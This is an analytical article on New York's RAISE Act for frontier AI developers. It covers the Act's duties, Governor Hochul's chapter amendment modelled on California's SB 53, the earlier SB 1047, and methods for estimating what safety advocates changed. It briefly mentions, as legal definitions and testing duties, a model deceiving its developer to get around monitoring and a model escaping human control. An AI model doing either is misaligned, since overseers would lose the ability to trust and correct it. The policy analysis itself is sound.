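# How AI safety advocates influenced New York's RAISE Act, and what the state would have enacted without them

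## The RAISE Act, its timeline and how New York amends a bill after passage

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law that requires companies training the largest artificial intelligence models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. It also forbids them to mislead the public about either. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. The rewritten version takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York is the second American state with a law of this kind, after California.

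People who act mainly to prevent mass deaths from advanced AI or the loss of human control over it ("safety-motivated" people) worked on the Act from its first draft. Most other AI bills in American state legislatures respond to other concerns, such as biased algorithms, lost jobs or harm to children.

### What the final law requires

The law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a *frontier model*, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Duties are heavier for *large* frontier developers, those whose revenue combined with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to a law firm's analysis, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only builds products on another company's model has no duties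 under the Act. Universities doing academic research are exempt, as is Empire AI, the state's research consortium.

The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe in detail how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models that it uses only internally. The danger it must address is "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical,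 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The company must review the framework every year. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state, it must also send officials a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

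Every frontier developer, large or small, has some lighter duties. It must publish a short report on each new model by the time of release, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The one clear near-miss on the list is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

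Two agencies enforce the act. The attorney general brings the lawsuits, and a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers, receives the reports and may write further rules. Starting in 2028, the office will also publish an annual account of what it has learned. Large developers pay for the office in proportional shares and file a statement with it every two years that identifies their owners.

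A large developer that fails to publish or report required information, makes a false statement, or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller company that ignores the 72-hour rule breaks the law without facing those fines. The new office can separately charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership statement. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Unlike the version the legislature passed in June 2025, the final law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

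### The two California bills

Much of what happened in New York is hard to understand without two California bills, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. The first, Senate Bill 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The technology industry ran a large lobbying campaign against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

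Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was Wiener's second attempt. It leaves out the first bill's ban on risky releases and relies on disclosure. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto of the first bill, and it took effect in January 2026.

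### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | First draft of the RAISE Act |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 5 March 2025 | Bores introduces the bill in the Assembly (A6453) |
| 27 March 2025 | Gounardes introduces it in the Senate (S6953) |
| 12 June 2025 | Both houses pass it |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| Early December 2025 | The legislature delivers the RAISE Act to Hochul |
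| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs it, with an agreement to amend |
| 6 January 2026 | Lawmakers introduce the amending bill (A9449, with S8828 in the Senate) |
| 11 March 2026 | The amending bill clears the legislature |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amending bill |
| 1 January 2027 | The final law takes effect |

The governor signed the RAISE Act six months after the legislature passed it, and the binding text followed three months later. Both delays come from a New York practice called the *chapter amendment*, in which the governor signs a bill on the legislature's promise to change it in the next session.

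### How a chapter amendment works

After both houses pass a bill, the state constitution sets no deadline for the legislature to send it to the governor. Senate rules allow 45 days for a bill that passed the Senate first, but sponsors can ask to hold it longer and normally do so until the governor "calls up" the bill. Reinvent Albany's *The Bill Passed*, a guide by a group that campaigns for open government, attributes this practice to the number of bills, with 1,007 passed in 2022. Governors call up the simple ones first and leave the contentious ones for December. Within a week of the RAISE Act's passage, MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, described this path for the bill and noted that the Senate had voted first. It cited a ban on non-compete clauses, which lawmakers passed in June 2023 and Hochul called up and vetoed on 22 December.

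Delivery starts a clock. The privacy professionals' association IAPP wrote that the RAISE Act would have died by pocket veto, a veto through inaction, if Hochul had not acted by the end of the year. The actual rule is less simple. According to Reinvent Albany, the governor has ten days, Sundays excluded, to act on a bill that reaches her by 21 December, and if she does nothing the bill becomes law. Only for a bill that arrives between 22 and 31 December does she have thirty days, after which silence kills it. (The group admits that it is no final authority and doubts that the late-December pocket veto is even constitutional.)

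The distinction matters because the RAISE Act was not one of the very late bills. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that the bill reached Hochul in early December, and City & State (2025), a magazine on New York politics, described 19 December as the deadline for nearly all the bills on her desk. If she had not acted by the deadline, the June text would have become law in full, including its ban on dangerous releases. To avoid that, she had to veto the bill or strike a deal.

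The deal-making happens in private. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) lists the usual participants as the governor, the Assembly speaker, the Senate majority leader, the bill's sponsors and their staffs. Lobbyists, advocates and state agencies press their views from outside. Hochul's opening position on the RAISE Act became public only because people who had seen it talked to reporters. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported on 11 December that her draft replaced the original text with language nearly identical to SB 53.

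When the two sides agree, the governor signs the original bill and issues a memorandum outlining the agreed changes. The sponsors then introduce a second bill with the agreed text, and both houses pass it, usually between January and March. No law requires them to. Reinvent Albany calls the arrangement a handshake, and knew of no case in which either side had broken such an agreement. In her memorandum on the RAISE Act, Hochul objected that the bill's duties for large models were broad and not specific enough.

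Until the governor signs the second bill, the first one is the law. Published accounts disagree on what this meant for the RAISE Act's effective date. One entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records that the Act came into force on 19 March 2026. Another, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists the *amended* duties as in force from that day, with a grace period. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), part of the state's online code, gives only 1 January 2027 as the effective date.

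The effective-date clauses of the two bills show that the original act took effect before the amendment could delay it. The passed bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Counting from 19 December 2025, that was 19 March 2026, and a note at the end of Counsel Stack's reprint of the unamended text, *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, still gives that date. The amending bill moves the date to 1 January 2027, but that change took effect only when Hochul signed it on 27 March, and no provision backdates it. The legislature had passed the amending bill on 11 March, but according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, it did not reach the governor until 20 March, the day after the original act's effective date.

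The unamended Act was in force for eight days, from 19 to 26 March 2026. A large developer that released a frontier model during that time was legally subject to the June text, including penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. This probably had almost no practical effect, since everyone concerned knew that the replacement had already passed. The amended duties have not yet applied to anyone, which rules out the version with a grace period.

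### Why the governor has the stronger hand

Both houses and the governor must agree to a chapter amendment, but in practice the governor has most of the power over the text, mainly because her veto is final. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024), an investigation for the news site New York Focus, reports that Democrats held veto-proof majorities for three consecutive legislative sessions up to early 2024 and never used them to override her. Richard Gottfried, who spent 52 years in the Assembly, told New York Focus that an override was "the nuclear option" and that governors have "bigger bombs". Her veto threat is also believable, since by the December 2025 deadline Hochul had signed 713 of the year's bills and vetoed 140, about one in six.

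Sponsors threatened with a veto usually accept the governor's changes, because even a much reduced bill gives them credit for a law and something to build on. Hochul's office took the public database out of Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal's bill to unmask the owners of shell companies. Hoylman-Sigal, who later co-sponsored the RAISE Act, afterward told Bragg and Mellins that a chapter amendment was better than a veto and that a sponsor could pursue the removed provisions later. Reinvent Albany, which had campaigned for the same bill, would have preferred a veto. Bragg and Mellins found that Hochul had amended roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate.

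Timing also matters, because by December the regular session is long over and the public is thinking about the holidays. Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group argued that lawmakers should pass a bill in January or February and send it to the governor at once, so that they would still be in session to override a veto. The RAISE Act passed in the last days of the session, so its sponsors did not have that option. Gounardes could in principle have released the hold on the bill in the summer and forced an early decision, though Hochul might well have vetoed it. By December Hochul could also bargain with a signed California law to copy, which had not existed in June.

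Hochul has complained that lawmakers pass some 500 bills in about a week, leaving no time to negotiate before the vote. A spokesman for her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo, defended amending bills after passage as better than having the same bills passed and vetoed every year. Critics such as Judith Enck, a former environmental adviser to two governors, say Hochul's office only ever weakens bills. The RAISE Act does not quite fit that description, since the final law has a dedicated oversight office that the June text lacked.

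Lawmakers also have some leverage, because vetoing a popular bill is embarrassing. Some hold out in the belief that the governor is bluffing, which Hoylman-Sigal called "a game of chicken until the very end" in City & State (2021). The RAISE Act's sponsors kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, though Berman and Oberfield report that others had tried hard to extend it to 15 days. This was a real concession, but the governor chose the outline of the text.

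The governor's control over the wording makes it hard to say what the original bill's drafters achieved. A chapter amendment needs a bill to amend, and Bores and Gounardes got one to Hochul. But if she could replace their text with California's, New York might have ended up with much the same law whoever had drafted the bill. This leaves open what the state would have enacted, if anything, without safety-motivated drafters.

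## What it means to ask what would have happened without safety advocates

*Counterfactual influence* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a particular cause, if everything else up to that point had stayed the same. For the RAISE Act, this means comparing New York's law with the law, if any, that the state would have had without some or all of the people who wanted a law because they feared an AI catastrophe.

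Influence in this sense differs from *contribution*, which means having helped, and from *credit*, which means public recognition. The large AI companies contributed to the RAISE Act. In an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), Bores said that he had sent his first draft to all the major developers and received several rounds of edits before the bill passed. Hardly anyone credits those companies with the law. Whether their edits changed much is a separate question.

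Claims of credit are weak evidence of influence, even when they are sincere. When Hochul signed the bill, its sponsors announced a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in a press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025). Hochul, who had just cut the bill down, wrote on X that New York was setting the national standard. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt observed that many groups will present themselves as the decisive force behind any new law. They argued that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation, and that all advocates have strong reasons to overstate their own part.

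### Replacement, speed-up and overdetermination

Suppose a councillor writes her town's ban on fireworks after a bad accident. Had she lost the last election, her opponent would have read about the same accident and written much the same ban. Because of this *replaceability*, her influence on whether the town has a ban is close to zero, even though she did all the work. She influenced only the details that differ between her draft and the one he would have written, such as higher fines that only she would have thought of. Bores wrote a bill, but judging his influence requires asking who else in Albany would have written one, and what that person would have left out.

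*Speed-up* means making something happen earlier than it otherwise would have. If parents campaign for a pedestrian crossing outside a school and get it in 2026, but the highways department had already planned to build one in 2029, the campaign's influence is three years of safer crossing. That is worth having, but it is much less than if the crossing would otherwise never have been built.

*Overdetermination* occurs when two causes are both at work and either would have been enough. If two groups in a city each collect enough signatures to force a referendum, the vote would still happen without one of the petitions, so each group's influence, measured alone, is zero. With neither petition, there would be no vote. In *Shapley values*, the forecaster and researcher Nuño Sempere (2019) points out that Leibniz would have invented calculus without Newton, and Newton without Leibniz, so removing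 one at a time assigns zero credit to each. Anyone who measures causes one at a time can therefore conclude that nobody was responsible for something that people plainly brought about.

### The three cases

"Without safety advocates" could describe several different worlds. Three of them matter for New York.

| Case | Who is missing | What still happens |
|---|---|---|
| No-Bores | Alex Bores | SB 1047 and SB 53 in California; safety groups remain active in New York |
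| No-advocates | Organised AI safety groups in New York | Bores writes his bill; SB 1047 and SB 53 in California |
| No-movement | Safety-motivated drafters and groups in both states | AI progress, the companies' own safety policies, and legislators with other worries about AI |

The obvious objection to claims that the New York campaign had a large influence is that the state would have copied California anyway. Some evidence supports this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the RAISE Act as taking up the "trust but verify" approach of California's SB 53, and the governor's opening offer was that law nearly word for word. The objection is serious when applied to Bores's influence, because without him SB 53 would still have been there for someone else to copy. It also has some force when applied to the influence of safety advocates, for the same reason.

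The reply fails in the no-movement case, because safety advocates helped to produce the law that New York would have copied. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 1047 was the first bill at state or national level to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, describes what followed. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and SB 53 was Wiener's attempt to put its recommendations into law. Three outside organisations formally sponsored SB 53, as California allows: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The wider coalition included trade unions and the AI company Anthropic as well as AI safety groups, so safety advocates were not solely responsible for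 SB 53. But without them there would probably have been no SB 1047, and so no veto, working group or SB 53 for Hochul to copy.

SB 1047 also influenced New York before there was an SB 53 to copy. In January 2025, Government Technology carried an MIT Technology Review report on an unpublished draft of the RAISE Act, which Bores hoped would answer many of the objections that had stopped SB 1047. Without SB 1047, Bores might have written no bill, or a very different one.

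The effects found in separate cases do not add up to the total effect. Suppose that the New York groups could have found another sponsor if Bores had never run for office, and that Bores could have passed his bill without the groups. Removing either Bores or the groups would then change little, but removing both might leave New York with no law. The overdetermined referendum works the same way. A small effect in the no-Bores case therefore does not show that safety advocates as a whole made little difference.

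### What evidence one case can provide

Nobody can rerun the 2025 session without Bores, and the bill's passage alone proves little about the advocates' influence. Teles and Schmitt compare the campaign for American health care reform, which succeeded in 2010, with the campaign for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions, which failed that year. Both had years of preparation and a great deal of money, and Teles and Schmitt suggest that the difference in outcome may have been mainly luck. Judging the RAISE Act campaign therefore requires examining how the bill became law, and four kinds of evidence are useful for this.

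The dates of the bill's drafts limit what could have influenced it. Bores told Tech Brew that he wrote his first draft in August 2024 and a second in December, published the bill in March 2025, and amended it in May and June. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, could therefore be the reason New York had a bill, but Newsom signed SB 53 too late, in September 2025, for that law to be the reason. Only Bores's account supports the August date, though the January 2025 press report confirms that a draft existed by that month.

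The final law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists ten subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover. The California committee's analysis lists the same ten for SB 53, in the same order and almost the same words. Since SB 53 came first, the match shows that New York copied California. It does not show why Hochul chose to copy, or whether she would have wanted any frontier AI law if Bores and Gounardes had not put one on her desk.

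People seldom understate their own achievements on purpose, so their statements against interest deserve more trust than their boasts. Bores told City & State (*Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025) that the sponsors had "moved it beyond SB 53". He meant this as a claim of success, but he was also conceding that California's law was the starting point. His remarks to Tech Brew, made while he was running for Congress, need more caution. He argued that an individual member can introduce bills that "wouldn't have happened without them", which a candidate would want voters to believe. He also admitted that one member is very unlikely to cast the deciding vote on a big piece of policy. His own theory of his influence is therefore about getting a bill started, and the way to test it is to ask what would have happened without him.

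The last kind of evidence is comparison with similar states. Bores named Illinois, Massachusetts, Vermont and Colorado as places where legislators had made similar efforts. If states without a legislator like Bores pass such laws, New York probably would have too. But states influence one another. Teles and Schmitt note that the state welfare reforms of the 1980s and early 1990s changed the national debate, and the RAISE Act or SB 1047 may have encouraged a legislator in Illinois. A law passed there after June 2025 is therefore imperfect evidence of what New York would have done by itself.

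### Process tracing

Political scientists weigh such evidence using *process tracing*. The researcher takes a claim about what caused an outcome in one case, works out what traces that cause would have left, and looks for them. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) describes the method's two main tests.

A *hoop test* looks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. Failing the test rules the claim out, but passing does not prove it. For example, if Bores and Gounardes wrote the text of the final law, most of the wording of the bill they passed in June 2025 should survive in it. But S. 8828 repeals the whole June article and replaces it with a new one modelled on SB 53, so the claim fails. Narrower claims remain possible, such as that the June bill gave Hochul the occasion to legislate and supplied a few of the terms.

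Mahoney's rule is that passing a test supports a claim more when the required evidence would otherwise be unusual. The claim that SB 1047 inspired Bores requires that SB 1047 came first, and it did, by about six months. But any frontier AI bill drafted since February 2024 would also have come after SB 1047, so the timing adds little support for the claim.

A *smoking-gun test* is a search for evidence that would be very hard to explain unless the claim were true. The best example in New York is the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. MultiState recorded it in the June 2025 bill, and it is in the final law, but City & State reported that Hochul's opening proposal had SB 53's 15 days instead. That is hard to explain unless the legislature's negotiators brought their own deadline back. The governor's lawyers could in principle have taken the number from the rules for reporting cybersecurity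 breaches, which MultiState noted have similar deadlines, but they would have had to tighten their own proposal unprompted, which is unlikely.

Failing a smoking-gun test is often only weak evidence against a claim. For example, an email in which Hochul's staff planned their own frontier AI bill in early 2024 would nearly prove that Bores was replaceable. If no such email surfaces, that hardly counts against the claim, because governors' offices seldom publish their internal email.

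Even the strong evidence on the 72-hour rule shows only where the deadline came from. It doesn't show whether another sponsor would have chosen the same deadline and defended it in December, or whether the safety groups had anything to do with it. Those are judgements about people's likely behaviour. Teles and Schmitt think such judgements are unavoidable, and compare a good evaluator of advocacy to an intelligence analyst, who pieces together official papers, insiders' accounts and known falsehoods.

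### Putting the judgements into a formula

The RAISE Act has many provisions, and the advocates may have mattered a great deal for one and not at all for another. So it makes sense to estimate their influence one provision at a time and add up the results:

influence = sum over all provisions of (p_actual − p_case) × v × t

Here p_actual is the probability that New York enacts the provision as things were, and p_case is the probability that it does so in the chosen case, such as no-Bores. The provision's value per year is v, in any unit, and t is the number of years it lasts. With hindsight, p_actual is 1 for everything in the final law and 0 for the deployment prohibition, which Hochul's rewrite removed. The difference p_actual − p_case would be negative if a campaign provoked opponents into defeating a provision that would otherwise have passed.

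In a hypothetical example, a provision is worth 10 units a year and lasts five years. Without its sponsor, it would have had a 60 per cent chance of enactment, so the sponsor's influence is 0.4 × 10 × 5 = 20 units. If the replacement law would have come two years later, the speed-up adds 0.6 × 10 × 2 = 12 units, for a total of 32.

The value of a provision depends on the case it is measured against. In the no-Bores case, New York's duty to publish a safety framework adds little, because SB 53 already requires most of the large developers covered by New York's law to publish one. In the no-movement case, SB 53 would not exist either, so it makes sense to value the duty itself, whichever state imposes it, and that is worth far more.

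How long the Act's separate effect will last is also uncertain. Teles and Schmitt urge funders to consider whether a reform will last, and contrast airline deregulation, which did, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which was gradually undone. Bores told Tech Brew that he would count it as a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. He hopes for a federal standard by then. That could end the Act's separate effect, though some of its influence would continue if it had helped bring about the federal standard.

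*Shapley values*, from cooperative game theory, offer another way to handle joint causes. They give each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could have joined, so the shares always sum to the total. Suppose a law needs the governor's signature and either of two legislators would sponsor the same bill. Simple subtraction gives the governor all the influence and each legislator none. The governor's Shapley share is two thirds and each legislator's is one sixth, by the arithmetic of a similar example in Sempere. Sempere prefers Shapley values partly because people who seek counterfactual influence can all join one project and each claim full credit for it. But the shares depend on how one counts the parties. In his example of a vaccination programme, a charity's share falls from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when he counts the government as ten organisations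 instead of one. Shapley values may well be a fairer way to share out praise, but they are the wrong tool for working out what New York would have enacted without Bores. If he were one of the two legislators in the example above, they would give him a sixth of the credit even though the law would have passed without him.

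## How Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes drafted the bill, and what came from California

Alex Bores wrote the first draft of the RAISE Act in August 2024, weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill he introduced the following March was recognisably a revision of SB 1047, but it left out several parts, including the requirement to be able to shut a model down. Bores amended the text twice more before the vote in June 2025, and the last amendment removed the yearly outside audit and whistleblower protections.

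### The sponsors and their reasons

Bores has a master's degree in computer science with a focus on machine learning. He told Tech Brew that he was the first Democrat in New York at any level with a degree in the subject and had worked in industry for almost a decade. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* (2025), he spent several years at Palantir, a data-analysis company, then worked at startups, including one that used AI to help banks fight money laundering and terrorist financing. At another startup, which later went under, he worked with early transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. He had not expected the technology to advance as fast as it did.

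Bores's main complaint, he told Transformer, was that the leading AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of the voluntary safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He said they were skipping the right safety checks and releasing models without public safety cards (documents describing a model's tests and known risks). He argued that a company with quarterly targets to meet or money to raise has a strong incentive to cut corners on safety, so government should set a minimum that every company knows the others must meet too.

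Bores also wanted to prevent a catastrophe. The bill "just tries to reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all", according to the memo he filed with it (quoted in MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, 2025). That makes him safety-motivated in the strict sense, at least for this bill. In a co-written op-ed, Bores (2025) compared the bill to asbestos and lead inspections and argued that governments had acted too late on financial markets, data privacy and social media.

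But Bores had other concerns about AI. On the day he introduced the RAISE Act, he introduced a second bill that would require AI companies to attach data to synthetic content showing its origin. He has also worked on bills about deepfakes, discrimination and transparency. He would probably have been writing AI bills in 2025 even if nobody had persuaded him that AI might kill large numbers of people.

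Gounardes came to the subject differently. He had already won a law to protect children online, against heavy lobbying by social media companies, and he told Transformer that he had not seen lobbying as intense since then. When the RAISE Act passed the Senate, he began his statement, published in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), by asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. He presented the bill as an ordinary, sensible safety precaution for a potentially dangerous product. The statement does not depend on a belief that AI could escape human control, and a legislator with his record might have supported many kinds of AI bill.

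### The early drafts and the companies' edits

According to Bores, the developers sent their edits as "red lines", copies of the text marked up with proposed changes. He received one round on the August draft, another on the December draft and a third after he published the bill.

Bores told Transformer that some companies offered "very substantive engagement" while others chose to send no feedback. He singled out Californian venture capital groups, which he said had declined to propose edits and had since become some of the most vocal groups spending money to kill the bill.

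Bores did not name a company that sent edits in either interview, or a clause he changed in response. He also had a reason to stress how much he had consulted, since trade groups were by then calling the bill unworkable and asking Hochul to veto it. His account is still believable in outline, because inventing it would have been risky when any of the companies could have contradicted him. It is harder to tell how much the edits changed the bill, and the best clues are the differences between its published versions.

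### What Bores kept from SB 1047 and what he left out

MIT Technology Review's *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces* (2025) gives the earliest detailed description of the bill's text, comparing an unpublished draft, presumably the December one, with SB 1047. Bores told the magazine that his team had studied the feedback on the California bill. "Parts of the criticism were in good faith," he said, and he had made many changes as a result.

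He kept SB 1047's central idea, that the developers of the largest models should write safety plans and let outsiders audit them. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. According to MultiState, the final version of SB 1047 used the same two figures. Few models qualified at the time. The magazine put GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about a tenth of the computing threshold, and Bores said he was not talking about any model that then existed.

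The draft left out four things:

- **The shutdown requirement.** SB 1047 would have made companies able to halt all operations of a model. Some critics said that this would hurt open-source developers, who cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. SB 1047 had an exemption for open-source models, but the complaint persisted, and Bores avoided the argument by dropping the requirement.
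- **The new agency.** SB 1047 would have set up a Board of Frontier Models to approve updates to the bill's definitions and rules. Bores's draft created no new body. This made the bill simpler, but it also meant that if the 10^26 threshold went out of date, the legislature would have to pass another law to change it.
- **The public computing cluster.** California would have created a state cloud computing service to support AI projects for the public good. New York's draft had nothing like it.
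- **The language about hackers.** SB 1047 referred to an "advanced persistent threat", a security term for skilled and well-resourced attackers, in connection with theft during training. Bores dropped the term but kept some of the idea, since the bill he introduced in March asks for cybersecurity protections that work against "sophisticated actors".

The draft kept SB 1047's narrow focus on catastrophe. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, told MIT Technology Review that defining critical harm only by the worst outcomes from the most advanced models overlooked workplace surveillance, injuries caused by algorithmic speed targets, and the strain that data centres put on power grids. An Albany legislator who took AI Now's advice in 2024 would have written a quite different bill.

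The table compares SB 1047 with three versions of the New York bill.

| Provision | SB 1047 | Draft described in January 2025 | Bill introduced in March 2025 | Bill passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same | Same | Same |
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Yes | Yes | Yes, every year | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
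| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| New state body | Yes | No | No | No |
| Public computing cluster | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Attorney general could ask a court to halt unsafe development | Yes | Yes |

### The bill as Bores introduced it

The New York State Senate's published text of 5 March 2025 lists Bores as the bill's only sponsor. The bill covers any "large developer" that has trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer must adopt a "safety and security protocol", publish a copy with sensitive details removed, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for someone else to repeat them. It must not release the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which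 means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts with limited human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Once a year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance, and publish the auditor's report. It must tell the attorney general about any safety incident within 72 hours. The 72-hour deadline, which Hochul's rewrite kept, therefore dates back at least to March 2025.

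Several provisions went beyond publishing plans and reporting accidents. A company had to publish a safety protocol before it began training its first frontier model, though it could leave out the testing sections. Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers could report dangers to the attorney general without retaliation, even if the company was obeying the law, and anyone who suffered retaliation could receive up to $10,000. Courts could disregard a company's corporate structure if it had set up affiliates to escape liability. Fines could reach 5 per cent of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and 15 per cent for a repeat violation.

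The memo Bores filed with the bill lists four duties for AI companies: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, do not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's analyst added a fifth, "don't deploy unsafe models", which the analyst said seemed "pretty important". Bores may have thought this ban followed from having a safety plan. He may also have preferred not to draw attention to his strictest clause, since the industry had defeated SB 1047, which contained a similar one.

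A week earlier, Wiener had added text to SB 53, but according to MultiState it contained only whistleblower protection and the computing cluster, two of the less controversial parts of SB 1047. Observers expected him to wait for Newsom's working group before adding safety rules. For a few months, the RAISE Act was therefore the main bill with SB 1047's core provisions, and its March text cannot have come from SB 53.

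### The amendments of May and June

Each time a sponsor amends a bill, New York reprints it with a new letter after its number. The RAISE Act had an A print and a B print, and the legislature passed the B print. Bores dates the amendments to May and June. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) lists the Senate's A print on 3 June and its B print on 10 June, two days before the vote.

The B print omits the March bill's outside audit, whistleblower section, safety protocol before training and clause on corporate structure. At least two of these, the audit and the whistleblower section, were removed at the last moment. On 9 June the Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) still objected to the A print's third-party audits, and according to a reader's comment on the blogger thezvi's post *RTFB* (2025), the A print protected whistleblowers and the B print did not.

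Some accounts of the passed bill missed the removal of the audit requirement. *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* (McKay, 2025) lists third-party audits among the bill's requirements. The text that the New York State Senate publishes requires only that developers review their own protocols every year. A trace of the audit requirement remains in a phrase that the protocol must enable the developer "or third party" to comply with the article. The accounts that include audits were probably based on an earlier print.

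Industry pressure most likely caused the cuts. On 12 May, eight trade associations and think tanks and an analyst from the Abundance Institute wrote to the leaders of both houses. Their letter, the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), objected to the annual audits, fines tied to computing costs and staff numbers, responsibility for what third parties do with a model, and the bill's reach beyond New York. The June text changed on each of these points.

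- **Audits.** The requirement disappeared. The Consumer Technology Association had added a practical objection, that there were not yet enough auditors to hire or agreed standards for them to apply.
- **Fines.** Flat maximums of $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, replaced the percentages. The two systems give the same result for a company that has spent $200 million on computing power. Below that, the new maximums are higher. A company that had spent $1 billion, however, would have seen its maximum first fine fall from $50 million to $10 million.
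- **Misuse by others.** Suppose that a terrorist uses a company's model to help make a nerve agent. Under the March text, the harm could count as the company's if its activities had made the attack substantially easier or more likely. The June text also requires that the attacker's conduct was a foreseeable result and that the company could reasonably have prevented it.
- **Reach.** A new clause limits the law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. That probably excludes very little, since a chatbot available on the internet is likely to operate in New York as well.

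The letter's signatories warned that the bill might require official approval before a company released or updated a model, but the March text had no such requirement. They also described the bill as creating broad liability for harm, although it gave the victims of a disaster no new right to compensation. Only the attorney general could sue over the safety duties, for fines and court orders, while employees could ask a court to stop retaliation against them. The definition of critical harm mainly determined which risks developers had to plan for.

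The letter may not have caused the changes that match it. Bores was receiving private edits throughout the spring, and legislators or committee staff may have asked for a simpler bill. When he made the last amendment, the bill was in the Assembly's Codes Committee, which might have had its own views about fines. The letter also can't explain every change, because its signatories said nothing about whistleblowers beyond objecting to fines tied to headcount.

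Other changes look like technical edits by companies or their lawyers. The March bill counted computing costs "used in training a model", while the June bill counts only the final training run. Developers usually run many experiments before the final run, so the change makes the $100 million threshold harder to reach. The June text also excludes distilled models (models trained on the output of a larger one) that cost $5 million or less, and lets companies remove more from the published protocol, including details that would compromise the privacy of employees or customers.

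Bores also made the bill stricter in a few places. The June text requires developers to test whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that increases the risk of critical harm. The protocol in the March bill did not require this. Loss of control is a central worry of people who fear AI catastrophe, so somebody with that concern was still influencing the text in its last weeks, possibly Bores himself. Under the June version, safety reports also go to the state's homeland security division as well as the attorney general, and an actual critical harm counts as a reportable incident. Both amendments left the deployment prohibition intact, though Hochul would later remove it.

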